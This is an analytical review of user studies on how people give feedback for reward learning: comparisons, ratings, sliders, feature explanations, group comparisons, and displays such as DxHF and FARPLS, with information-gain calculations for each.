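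The gradual method was easier to understand, though. Eight of the 13 people who used it described the robot as learning step by step or moving further from the goal, while only one of the 13 who used EARLY recognised that the robot asked about areas where it lacked confidence. Participants then chose ten starting positions without guidance. Robots trained on these demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% in the gradual group and 0% in the EARLY group. Much of that gap may come from the learning algorithms. When trained on demonstrations from a single expert, the gradual method solved the same task every time and EARLY solved it about 40% of the time.

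Neither study directly tests comparison queries. Racca and colleagues studied the flow of a robot's questions, not how close two trajectories were in value. In the study by Hou and colleagues, the robot already had a programmed reward and learned from demonstrations how to obtain it.

Researchers could test how ease affects people's answers to comparison questions by changing only the order of the questions. They could give two groups the same 20 questions, sorted by topic for one group to make them easier and shuffled for the other. Bayes' rule multiplies the same probabilities whatever the order, so identical answers would produce identical final beliefs. If the sorted questions led to a better learned reward, people must have answered them better.

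### Why the benefit of ease is hard to isolate

The next table lists the main comparisons in which people answered a robot's queries. The last column gives other changes that could explain the improvement.

| Change | Were the questions easier? | Was the result better? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain replaced volume removal | Yes | Yes, by stated preference | Fewer questions were uninformative |
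| CRED replaced random trajectories | Yes | Yes for roads, uncertain for the table | The program searched for more informative pairs and scenes |
| The robot gave an explanation | Yes | Yes | Answers focused on the neglected feature |
| The robot used the informed prior | No clear difference | Yes | Questions focused on the neglected feature |
| A pre-trained model replaced PEBBLE, window task | Yes, for one user | Yes | The robot had learned from other tasks |
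| A pre-trained model replaced PEBBLE, reaching task | No clear difference | Yes | The robot had learned from other goals |

Better information or prior knowledge improved the result even when people noticed no difference in difficulty. None of these comparisons varied only the difficulty of the questions. The studies give good reason to use methods such as CRED, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from easier questions.

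In the 2019 study, the two methods' own formulas tie ease and information together. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants easier questions could add a weight, here called λ, to the second term of information gain, the teacher's own uncertainty:

score = H(answer) − λ × H(answer, given ω)

The score is ordinary information gain at λ = 1 and depends only on the learner's uncertainty at λ = 0. For questions with two options, the λ = 0 score gives the same ranking as volume removal, because both scores depend only on how evenly the answers are likely to split.

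The 2019 study therefore compared λ = 0 with λ = 1. According to the choice rule, raising λ from 0 to 1 makes questions both easier and more informative, so the study couldn't separate the two effects. Above 1, the program starts to give up information to make questions easier. Comparing λ = 1 with λ = 2 would show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, but Bıyık and colleagues leave that experiment for future research.

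The comparison studies also measured learning speed only per query. Bıyık, Merker and Tung and their colleagues don't report how long people took to answer. Hejna and Sadigh report that whole sessions lasted from about 22 minutes to an hour, but they couldn't fully separate answering time from training time. If easier questions mainly save time, these studies would have missed the benefit. They could also have missed time teachers spent waiting, since CRED has to search through many scenes and trajectories before each question.

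### An experiment that would isolate it

To isolate the effect of ease, researchers could give people questions that differ in difficulty but have the same information gain. Suppose ten candidate rewards remain, all equally likely, and β is 1. In a hard question, option A scores 2 points higher than B under five candidates and 2 points lower under the other five. The teacher picks the better option 88% of the time, so the answer provides 0.47 bits on average. In an easy question, A scores 8 points higher under nine candidates and 8 points lower under the tenth. The teacher is almost never wrong, but the learner can usually predict the answer, so it also provides 0.47 bits on average.

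Each participant would answer a block of easy questions and a block of hard ones, with the order of the blocks randomised. Separate blocks are important because the effort of answering builds up. Bıyık and colleagues mixed the two methods' questions together, so anyone tired or annoyed by the hard questions was still tired or annoyed when answering the easy ones. Separate blocks would also let the researchers measure workload after each one.

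The program would have to match the questions again after every answer, because each answer changes the candidates' probabilities. The researchers would also need many participants, because answers to easy questions of this kind vary widely in how much information they provide. Nine times out of ten, the answer is A, which provides only 0.15 bits. The rest of the time it is B, which identifies the true reward with near certainty and provides about 3.3 bits. If one block happened to get a few more B answers, it could look much better than the other.

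The two questions provide the same amount of information only if people make mistakes as often as the choice rule predicts. If they are wrong on 25% of the hard questions instead of the predicted 12%, those questions provide 0.19 bits each. The researchers should therefore measure error rates on similar questions in a pilot study with other people.

The researchers would then have to decide which estimate of information gain to match. Matching the predicted gain would test whether programs that rely on the choice rule should ask easier questions than they do now. Matching the gain calculated from measured error rates would test whether ease has benefits beyond accuracy, such as quicker answers or less fatigue. In both versions, the researchers should tell participants exactly how much each feature matters, score the learned reward on new trajectories, and plot the results against the number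 of queries and the minutes spent answering.

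## Experiments comparing ratings, comparisons and other kinds of question

Two studies that had the same people give both ratings and comparisons found little sign that comparisons are easier, though researchers often choose them for that reason. Simple good-or-bad ratings seemed no harder than comparisons, and people gave them faster in most of the tasks. An easier format isn't always better, however, because people may teach more per minute with a harder one.

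### Four formats in two tasks

Koppol and colleagues had each of their 144 participants answer five questions in each of four formats. In the spacecraft task, participants landed the simulated spacecraft themselves with the keyboard, gave a video of a landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and used a slider to mark the best stretch of a video. In the image captioning task, they typed a caption, judged a caption, chose between two captions, and marked the parts of an image that best justified its caption. The researchers balanced the order of the formats across participants.

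The table compares the thumbs format, which is the simplest kind of rating, with comparisons.

| Measure | Spacecraft | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | Higher for comparisons (p < 0.006) | No significant difference |
| Time per answer | Longer for comparisons (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Confidence in each answer | Lower for comparisons (p < 0.01) | Lower for comparisons (p < 0.01) |
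| Unnecessary complexity | No significant difference | Higher for comparisons (p < 0.008) |
| Reaction to the pink circle | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Preferred format | Comparisons | Thumbs |

Comparisons have an advantage only in the last row. People in the spacecraft task liked demonstrations most, followed by comparisons, thumbs and marking, although they found comparisons slower and more effortful than thumbs. In the captioning task, the order of preference was thumbs, comparisons, demonstrations and marking.

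Besides getting the highest effort ratings, marking was the most frustrating format and the hardest to use in both tasks, and it took people the longest. Answer times differed between formats in both tasks, much more strongly for captions. The F statistic, which compares the differences between formats with the remaining variation, was 28.8 for the spacecraft and 166.3 for captions. For reaction times to the circle it was only 6.6 and 20.0. (For the effort ratings, the paper prints test statistics of about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁵. Values that small would mean no difference at all, so they are probably p-values printed in the wrong place.)

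In the spacecraft task, people reacted to the circle more slowly during demonstrations than during thumbs ratings. While demonstrating, they were steering with the keyboard and also had to press a key to respond to the circle, so their slower reactions may have little to do with working memory.

The spacecraft task may have made ratings unusually easy. Half of the landings succeeded and half failed, so people could decide whether to give a thumbs-up by checking whether the craft had landed. If the researchers paired the videos at random, about half of the comparisons would have shown two successes or two failures, which are harder to choose between. A task where behaviour varies only by degree has no such obvious line between good and bad ratings.

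Koppol and colleagues measured load and usability but did not train a reward on the answers, so their results can't show which format is best for teaching. For example, a thumbs-up for a successful landing takes little effort, but the program can't learn from it whether the landing was smoother than the last one.

### Half an hour with each format

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on people's answers. Twenty participants taught a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The clips lasted one or two seconds.

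People gave an average of 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, which is about 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison. On the running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs that looked very similar. In the questionnaires, participants generally described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging, and thought they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

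Agents trained on ratings did at least as well as agents trained on comparisons after the same amount of human time. White and colleagues measured running and swimming by the programmed reward. They had no such reward for the backflip, so they judged videos of the best results themselves and preferred the backflip learned from ratings. Each group had only six or seven people, and the paper gives no significance tests for these results.

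On the running task, ratings and comparisons did about equally well on average across all seven participants. Ratings did better when White and colleagues averaged only the three best participants, but selecting people by their results hides failures. One person's ratings produced an agent that scored below −10, while every other run on that task ended with a positive score. The researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood the task. But the person whose ratings failed must have got a positive score with comparisons, so a misunderstanding doesn't fully explain the result. Occasional failures like this would matter to anyone relying on a single teacher.

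The study may also have underestimated how well ratings work, because it allowed only two grades. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated clips of running on scales with two to eight grades, with three runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven grades worked better than those with two or eight. The paper suggests that people find it difficult to give each grade a clear meaning when there are many. However, the best number of grades also varied between tasks with simulated ratings, which don't involve this difficulty. More grades improved results on a two-legged walking task but worsened them on a four-legged one.

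### A rating as a comparison with a borderline

White and colleagues' learner needs a rule for how people rate, just as a learner that uses comparisons needs a choice rule. Their rule first scales the predicted rewards of the clips to run from 0 to 1, then divides that range into grades. A clip with reward R receives the grade between boundaries b₁ and b₂ with a probability proportional to

exp(−k(R − b₁)(R − b₂))

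where k sets how reliable the ratings are. With two grades and a single boundary b between them, the formula simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(R − b)))

This is the standard choice rule with k in place of β and b in place of the second clip's reward. In effect, the person compares the clip with an imaginary one on the borderline between good and bad. A rating is therefore hard when the clip is close to the borderline, just as a comparison is hard when the two clips are nearly tied.

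In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took about 1.6 times as long as a rating, so it had to provide about 1.6 times as much useful information to be as efficient. Good-or-bad ratings and two-way comparisons can each provide at most one bit, so no comparison can make up for the extra time if a rating provides more than 0.62 bits.

Suppose the household robot is again working out whether its owner prefers a speed of 2, 5 or 8 m/s. The owner calls a clip good half the time when its speed is 2 m/s away from the preferred one, and the robot knows this. If k and β are both 1, with rewards measured in points, a rating of a clip at 2 m/s provides 0.47 bits, or 6.5 bits per minute at the study's pace. The comparison between 3 and 7 m/s provides 0.58 bits, or 5.0 per minute. The most informative comparison, between about 0 and 7.5 m/s, provides 0.74 bits, or 6.4 per minute, almost as many as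 the rating.

Ratings would lose this small advantage if the robot also had to learn where the owner's borderline was. The advantage would be larger if the clips were long and people had to watch both clips in a comparison one after the other.

Ratings on a good-or-bad scale can also become less informative as the agent improves. If 95% of clips count as good, a rating provides at most 0.29 bits, while the result of a comparison between two good clips can still be hard to predict. White and colleagues note that their method doesn't distinguish between clips with the same grade, and suggest using ratings first and comparisons later for refinement.

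### Whether ratings drift

The usual argument against ratings is that people's standards change. If someone becomes more lenient during a session and their borderline drops by one point, a clip that they would have called good half the time now gets that rating 73% of the time. A program that assumes a fixed borderline will then score later clips too high. In a comparison, the shift affects both clips equally and cancels out.

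White and colleagues' method allows for people who are consistently lenient or harsh by setting the grade boundaries so that the predicted share of clips in each grade matches the share the person put there. But it uses the same boundaries for all the ratings collected so far, so it can't detect a change in the person's standards partway through.

Neither study measured drift. Koppol and colleagues cite O'Connor and Cheema (2018) for the claim that ratings shift, but their own participants answered only five questions in each format, too few to show a gradual change. White and colleagues mention that attention and fatigue might make ratings inconsistent but leave this for future research. Their half-hour sessions were long enough for a simple test, such as showing some clips at both the start and the end.

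Shubatt and Yang's experiments with gambles provide better evidence that people distort values when they judge options one at a time. However, those participants had to state exact amounts of money or chances of winning, which is much harder than calling a two-second clip good or bad. The studies with two grades contradict the claim that ratings are harder to give than comparisons, though it may still be true of finer scales.

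### Comparing groups of clips

A comparison can also involve more than two clips. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that arranges an agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The teacher picks two groups from the chart, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program also suggests groups on which its reward models disagree.

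The program turns each answer into several preferences. If one group has five clips and the other has three, it forms five pairs so that every clip appears at least once. The researchers also tried forming all possible pairs, 15 in this example, but agents trained this way often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten experts in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to teach a one-legged robot to hop forward. After half an hour of training in both, they spent 21 minutes giving answers with each. The researchers told them to judge clips by how far the robot moved to the right, and to break ties by its height.

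| Measure | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences in equal time | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that disagreed with the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |

The group interface produced the better robot in seven of the ten cases. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for the difference in reward, because the sample was small. Participants found the group interface more efficient and more useful but harder to use. The participant whose group session produced the best robot in the study said the group interface allowed more comparisons at once, but called the pairwise interface less mentally demanding.

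Comparing groups of clips took more effort but did not lead to more errors. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest that mistakes about individual clips partly cancel out when people judge a whole group. For example, someone who judges each clip with an independent error and chooses correctly between two single clips 73% of the time would be right 89% of the time when comparing the averages of two groups of four clips with the same reward gap. Participants could also look for groups that were clearly different, and they found about a third of their comparisons by exploring the chart. Their lower error rate may therefore come partly from easier pairs.

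The extra preferences are probably worth less than the same number of separate answers. If someone misjudges two groups, a single click can produce several wrong labels. A correct answer can also produce a wrong label. For example, a group of clips with rewards of 5 and 3 is better on average than one with rewards of 4 and 2, but if the program pairs the clip with reward 3 with the clip with reward 4, it records a preference for the worse clip.

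Across six tasks, the paper's simulated teachers made 400 comparisons either between pairs or between groups. Comparing groups chosen by the program produced an average of 1,209 preferences, and the final agents scored 41% higher than with pairs, though this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, these groups did significantly worse than pairs, so their benefit seems to come entirely from producing more preferences.

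Another simulated teacher chose the groups itself, covering the range from bad to good behaviour. Its agents scored 69% higher than those trained on pairs, a statistically significant difference. With equal numbers of preferences, its agents still had the highest average score, but their lead over those trained on pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). This teacher also had an advantage over any person, because it chose the groups by their true average rewards, while a person would have to watch the clips to know which were good.

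### Showing how strong a preference is

A comparison doesn't reveal how much better the chosen option is. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, replaced the choice with a slider. A person moves it towards the better trajectory, and further if the preference is stronger. In their model, the slider's position is

position = (R_A − R_B) / s + random error

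where s is the reward gap at which a person moves the slider all the way to one end. The position can't go beyond −1 or 1, and the program rounds it to the nearest mark on the slider. Some people reserve the ends for extreme differences while others use them often, so the program has to learn s along with the reward.

Suppose the household robot knows that s is 4 points for its owner. It shows clips at 3 and 7 m/s, and the owner moves the slider halfway towards the slower one. If the owner made no error, the reward gap is 2 points, so the preferred speed is 4 m/s. The robot could get the same number from ordinary comparisons only by repeating the question and counting the owner's mistakes.

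In simulations of a driving task, simulated teachers answered questions either with a slider or with a comparison that included an "about equal" button. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, the alignment between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the comparison. With random questions, it was 0.75 and 0.64. The teachers had the same amount of random error in both formats, so these results overstate the slider's benefit if it makes people less careful about which side they choose.

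Wilde and colleagues then tested the slider in two experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Participants taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink by answering ten questions with each method. After pilot trials, the researchers set the standard deviation of the random error to 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. With that much error, someone whose true preference is at 0.3 would set the slider on the wrong side of the middle about 16% of the time.

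Even so, rewards learned from slider answers predicted people's answers to ten new questions significantly better, whether the program chose the original questions at random or by information gain. In the main analysis, the new questions also used the slider, which favored programs that already had data on how far a person tends to move it.

Participants rated the best trajectory under each learned reward, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the slider and the comparisons. In the simulations, comparisons chosen by information gain already led to 97% of the best possible reward, so more precise answers may have had little room to improve the result. Participants also found the slider slightly but consistently harder to use, and no more expressive. The slider may therefore be unnecessary if the only goal is for a robot to serve a drink well.

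### Asking for the reason

Instead of asking how strong a preference is, a program can ask what caused it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, had people choose between two ways of driving a car and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. The program assumes that people usually name the feature that contributes most to the reward gap. The probability of naming feature i is proportional to

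exp(β_F × |weight of feature i × difference in feature i|)

where β_F plays the same role as β in the choice rule.

This second question can make an easy comparison informative. Suppose the household robot is again trying to learn whether low speed or distance from the wine glasses matters twice as much to its owner. It shows two clips, one of which is two units better on both features. The owner will choose that clip in either case, so the choice provides no information about the weights. The second question does. If speed matters twice as much, it contributes 4 points to the gap between the clips and distance contributes 2. With β_F at 1, the owner then names speed 88% of the time, and the answer provides 0.47 bits about the weights.

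The method relies on people knowing why they prefer something and on features they can understand. A reward based on the internal workings of a neural network might have no features that a program could name.

In a pilot study with a few people, Basu and colleagues found that comparisons became more reliable when people also answered the second question. The average estimate of β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which would raise accuracy on a one-point gap from 83% to 99.6%. People agreed that naming the feature helped them compare. But the program also began favouring pairs of clips that differed in only a few features. Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that such pairs would be easier anyway, so we can't tell from the pilot how much the extra question helped.

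In the main study, ten people answered 20 queries with the second question and 20 without it. When they later saw the driving learned from each set, they chose the one learned with the second question 74% of the time. However, the two sets did not take equal effort, because each query with the second question could include two answers. Basu and colleagues don't report how long the answers took. Most participants considered the extra work worthwhile.

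Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" when asked for a feature. This improved learning when simulated teachers gave that answer for features that contributed about equally. For one set of true weights, the option raised the probability that the program assigned to them after 40 queries from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also took this possible answer into account in choosing its queries, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers attribute this drop to volume removal, which they suspect works badly with this model of the teacher.

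### Asking which comparison is easier

In *Comparing Comparisons*, a person sees two pairs of trajectories, says which pair is easier to compare, and then gives a preference for that pair only. Under the standard choice rule, the easier pair has the larger reward gap, so the program learns from the first answer which of the two preferences is stronger.

For example, the household robot could show the owner one pair that differs by one unit of speed and another that differs by one unit of distance from the glasses. If the owner finds the speed pair easier, speed probably matters more to them. As with the question about features, the owner never has to weigh an advantage against a disadvantage within a pair.

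But a pair may be easier for reasons unrelated to preference. If the camera shows speed clearly but distance poorly, the owner will find the speed pair easier even if distance matters more to them. The program would then learn that speed matters more, and further answers using the same camera would reinforce the mistake.

*Comparing Comparisons* predicts that this format will reduce cognitive load, because people can leave the harder pair unanswered. But they still have to look at up to four clips and think about both pairs to decide which is easier. A user study that measures time and workload could test whether this takes less effort than answering one of the comparisons.

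### Demonstrations and the cost of waiting

Demonstrations can provide more information than comparisons, but people can't always demonstrate a task well. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proposed starting with a demonstration and using comparisons to refine what the robot learned from it. In three simulated tasks, ten comparisons after one demonstration taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone. Although the demonstrations came from a planner that knew the true reward, starting with three led to slower learning than starting with one on the robot-arm task.

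The paper also offers a proof that collecting demonstrations first provides at least as much information as collecting them last. A demonstration provides the same amount of information whenever it is collected, but a program that has already seen one can choose better comparisons. This argument works for a single comparison. For a series, the proof assumes that choosing the best comparison at each step is at least as good as any other series, but the paper itself says that information gain does not guarantee this.

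Fifteen people tested the combined method on a real Fetch robot, which they had to move towards a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the demonstration-only method, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With the combined method, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. Participants thought the robot did the task better when taught with the combined method, and most preferred that method for future use.

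Many participants struggled to steer the arm, yet they did not find the combined system significantly easier (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting for each comparison to be generated, which took about 45 seconds, or more than 11 minutes over 15 comparisons. The questions themselves may have been easy to answer, as in Merker and colleagues' study, where answering queries took much less physical effort than moving a robot's arm, but the waits were also part of the teachers' experience.

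A long wait for the program to choose a question also changes which format makes the best use of a teacher's time. At White and colleagues' pace, a comparison takes 6.9 seconds and a rating 4.3. If the program needed 45 seconds to choose either one, the totals would be 51.9 and 49.3 seconds. A comparison would then need to provide only 5% more information than a rating to be as informative per second, instead of about 60% more. The wait also favours groups, sliders and questions about features, because the few extra seconds they take to answer add little to the total.

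A designer could instead shorten the wait by having the program prepare the next question while the teacher answers the current one. The program would have to choose that question without knowing the latest answer, so it might learn slightly less from it. This would usually be worthwhile to avoid a 45-second delay.

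## Experiments with displays and training that help people answer

Designers can also keep the question the same but change how it is displayed, or train people to answer it. These experiments test the effect of difficulty more directly than most of those above, because people choose between the same options with and without help. Two displays made answers more accurate or more consistent, but people took longer to answer. Training people to judge by a particular rule changed both their answers and what those answers meant.

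### Splitting long responses into claims

To compare two long responses from a language model, annotators have to remember the claims in each, find the parts that correspond and weigh the differences. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a display that does some of this work for them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o splits every sentence in the two responses into claims with one piece of information each, reusing the original words as far as possible. For example, "Soak the stain in cold water and wash it at 30 degrees" would become two claims. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the display shows less relevant claims in lighter grey. The program then links claims with similar meanings across the two responses, and GPT-4o labels each link with a keyword. The full responses stay on the screen beside the claims, and annotators can hide the claims.

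Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers online. Each compared five pairs of responses with DxHF and five with a plain side-by-side display. The ten pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers left out pairs that required specialist knowledge, contained a short response or had responses that differed in length by more than 30 words. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the dataset's label for the more helpful response.

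Participants were right 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the plain display, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). They also rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Among the 138 participants who did not give the top rating, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

If the researchers excluded whole participants, these figures imply that the other 22 did about 6 points worse with DxHF. They gave only 110 answers with each display, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But it would fit comments from participants who found DxHF distracting or needlessly complex for simple pairs. Some said they would use DxHF for complex questions and the plain display for simple ones.

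Some of the answers that counted as wrong may have been honest disagreements with Anthropic's annotators. If DxHF helped people notice that a label was wrong, their measured accuracy would fall. There were only ten pairs, so a single questionable label could affect the result considerably. The statistical test accounts for differences between participants but not between pairs, so it doesn't show how well the result would carry over to other responses.

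To find out which features helped, Shi and colleagues had 36 other people use the full display, a version without links and a version without the grey shading. The accuracies were 66.7%, 65.7% and 63.0% (72, 71 and 68 correct answers out of 108). These differences are too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, although participants rated the full display the most useful. All three versions split the responses into claims, so the experiment couldn't test whether splitting them helped.

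The paper's simulations are weak evidence for splitting. Simulated annotators did better with claims than with full responses, especially when β was below 2. However, the printed formula adds up the claims' scores, while the text calls the result an average. A full response gets a single score between 0 and 1, so two responses differ by at most 1, and accuracy at β = 1 is at most 73%. Totals over ten claims can differ by much more. If the researchers used the printed formula, the simulated annotators made fewer random errors simply because the scores were larger.

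### Whether the extra time is worthwhile

People took 18 seconds longer on average to answer with DxHF, and they must have given fewer correct answers per minute. The text of the paper doesn't give the average time for each display, but DxHF could have led to more correct answers per minute only if answers with the plain display took more than 236 seconds on average. The whole session lasted about 30 minutes, which is at most 180 seconds for each of the ten comparisons.

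Correct answers per minute is a misleading measure, however, because guessing gets half the answers right. Someone who guesses every five seconds gives six correct answers a minute but teaches the learner nothing.

Information gain accounts for this. Suppose two equally likely candidate rewards predict different winners. An answer with the plain display, which is right 61.6% of the time, then provides 0.039 bits, and an answer with DxHF, which is right 66.3% of the time, provides 0.078 bits, twice as much. DxHF therefore yields more information per minute as long as an answer with the plain display takes more than about 18 seconds. People almost certainly need longer than that to read and compare two responses of at least five sentences each.

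This estimate depends heavily on the gain in accuracy, which is uncertain. It also assumes that the dataset's labels are right and that people's mistakes are independent. Some of the gain may come from people spending more time on each pair, which the researchers could test by adding a plain display that makes people wait before answering.

### Showing what a robot did

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) began by asking what people find hard about comparing robot trajectories. Twelve people compared 36 pairs of videos in which a robot arm moved a can from one table to another. They then watched recordings of their sessions and explained their choices.

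Participants had trouble deciding what to look for because they didn't know what the robot might do. One considered it essential that the robot didn't knock the can over, then changed his priorities when he saw it push a can down and still pick it up. People also missed details, such as a slight collision between the can and the table. Some features, such as the force of a collision, don't show up on video at all. Several people became bored or tired, and one called the task "incredibly tedious".

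The researchers designed FARPLS to address all three problems. Buttons replay important moments, such as collisions and the can's highest point, and charts show when a trajectory is unusual, for example in its path length or estimated power use. The program starts with varied pairs so that people see a range of behaviour early. It repeats a pair after roughly every ten new ones. If the two answers match, the person sees a message praising them for being careful. Otherwise, they see a suggestion to take a break.

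Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to FARPLS or a plain display. Each person compared 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones. The ratings in the table are on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Plain display | FARPLS | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | Yes |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes | Yes |
| Mental challenge | 3.28 | 3.00 | No |
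| Confidence in answers | 4.81 | 5.29 | No |
| Ease of choosing criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | Yes |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | Yes |

The extra information did not make the task feel significantly harder, although the researchers measured mental challenge with only one question. The time per pair fell more steeply with FARPLS as people gained practice, so FARPLS might add less time per pair in a longer session.

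If we treat the repeated pairs as two-way choices with independent errors, we can estimate that people were right about 88% of the time with the plain display and 94% with FARPLS. Each answer with FARPLS would then provide about 43% more information, but people took 39% longer, so they would provide information at about the same rate with either display.

This estimate may favour FARPLS. The same charts appear each time a pair is shown, so someone who always follows them will give the same answer even if they care little about the features they show. The messages may also have alerted people to the repeated pairs, and the early repeats probably involved easier comparisons. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model, so they could not check whether the more consistent answers produced a better one.

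People who used the plain display were about as confident as the FARPLS group, though they were less consistent. In interviews, 14 of the 21 said they had overlooked contact force, and 18 said they had overlooked power use. People can't easily report a difficulty they haven't noticed, so self-reports will tend to miss the benefit of a display that reveals hidden differences.

### Teaching people a rule for comparing

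The training in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* aims to make people answer the way the learner's formula assumes. Participants compared short clips of a van driving around a grid. They knew a move usually loses one point, a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50.

Suppose one clip shows a van making three moves away from its destination and collecting two coins, while another shows a van making three moves towards it and collecting none. The first van is 2 points ahead, but the second is six moves closer to the destination and can finish 4 points ahead. People who judge by the reward collected prefer the first clip, while people who judge by regret prefer the second. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret their answers.

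The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two rules, judging clips by reward or by regret. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, they displayed each clip's reward or regret. In another, with ten per group, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and gave them practice with feedback. They repeated this training with new participants, who then had to apply the rule in a different game. In the last experiment, with nine people per group, they changed only the wording of the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "immediate outcomes" to encourage judging by reward, or "better decision-making" to encourage judging by regret.

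| Help | Rule | Did answers move towards the rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Reward collected | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Reward collected | Yes | No |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Reward collected | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
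| Changing the question | Reward collected | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the quantity isn't practical, because computing it requires the reward that the program is meant to learn. Changing the wording takes almost no effort, but its effects were small and sometimes unexpected. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to encourage a third rule, based on expected outcomes, significantly shifted answers towards regret instead.

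The researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without significance tests. In the last column, training people to judge by reward collected made their answers fit the formula better but did not improve the learned reward. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the formula. If two clips have the same number of moves, adding a point to every move raises both totals equally, so comparing the clips can't show whether moves lose or earn points. This matters because if moves earned points, the van would score highest by never arriving. Most pairs in the experiment had clips of equal length.

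The researchers suspect that cognitive load cancelled the effect of regret training on answers in the new game, and they also blame it for people's trouble focusing. But people trained to judge by regret rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 out of 7, which doesn't suggest exhaustion. People trained to judge by reward collected rated it 1.2. The researchers also note that untrained people already judged much as the regret rule predicts, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation.

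Training also takes time. The researchers based pay on $15 an hour and paid $7.50 in the training experiment, which implies a session of about 30 minutes. People who weren't taught a rule took about half as long. The extra 15 minutes is 18 seconds for each of the 50 answers, about the same as the extra time with DxHF. But people need the training only once, so for someone who gave 500 answers, it would add less than two seconds per answer.

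The results also apply only to attentive people who understood the game. The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment for failing the checks, then recruited replacements.

### Whether training changes the preference itself

Once people learn to ignore where the van ends up, their answers may no longer reflect what they want. When participants in the first training experiment were asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, their ratings averaged 4.2 out of 7 for the reward-collected rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. Some people evidently answered by a rule they often disagreed with.

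The paper replies that training doesn't change a person's reward function, only how they use it to answer. For example, someone can think that winning a lottery is better than losing it and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Which judgement they give depends on whether they are asked about outcomes or decisions, but their values stay the same.

This reply works well for the experiments because participants had learned a fixed scoring system before the researchers steered their answers. A household robot's owner has no such system, so it would be much harder to tell whether training had changed what the owner wanted. The learner must also assume that people answer by the rule they were taught. If people answer by immediate outcomes and the learner assumes they answer by regret, it will infer that they want the van to take detours for coins.

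The paper also points out that every way of asking influences the answer. It cites studies in which people changed their decisions because they believed they were training an AI system. Even a plain question such as "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to choose their own rules, which may differ. This is a good reason to tell people what kind of judgement to make, but not to tell them what to value. Asking a robot's owner to judge the whole route clarifies the question, but emphasising the wine glasses may change the answer, as may the explanations in Merker and colleagues' study that named a neglected feature.

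Training might also improve answers simply by teaching people the game better. The paper says its full results rule this out. But in the first training experiment, the researchers removed only 1 of 11 people who learned regret, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups. Learning regret may have helped people understand the game, though the difference could be chance.

### When help steers the answer

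A display can influence people unintentionally. Suppose someone asks a language model how to remove a stain, and one response includes a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia. If the model behind DxHF's shading gives the warning a low relevance score, DxHF will show it in pale grey, even though it may be the most important difference between the responses.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their display could introduce bias. To guard against this, it keeps the claims close to the original wording and order and lets people read the full text, but the shading could still be misleading. One participant warned that people who read only the claims might miss the overall impression, and the researchers consider DxHF unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence.

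The researchers also found that answers varied less between people who used DxHF. The display may have helped everyone notice the same real differences, or it may have drawn everyone's attention to the same misleading claim. Showing some annotators randomly chosen shading would help distinguish these explanations. If their answers followed the shading, the display would be influencing their judgment.

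The risk grows as AI systems do more of the work. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) suggests that language models could summarise long outputs and mark possible problems. This might let people judge work too complex for them to evaluate alone, but they would depend on the model to choose what they see.

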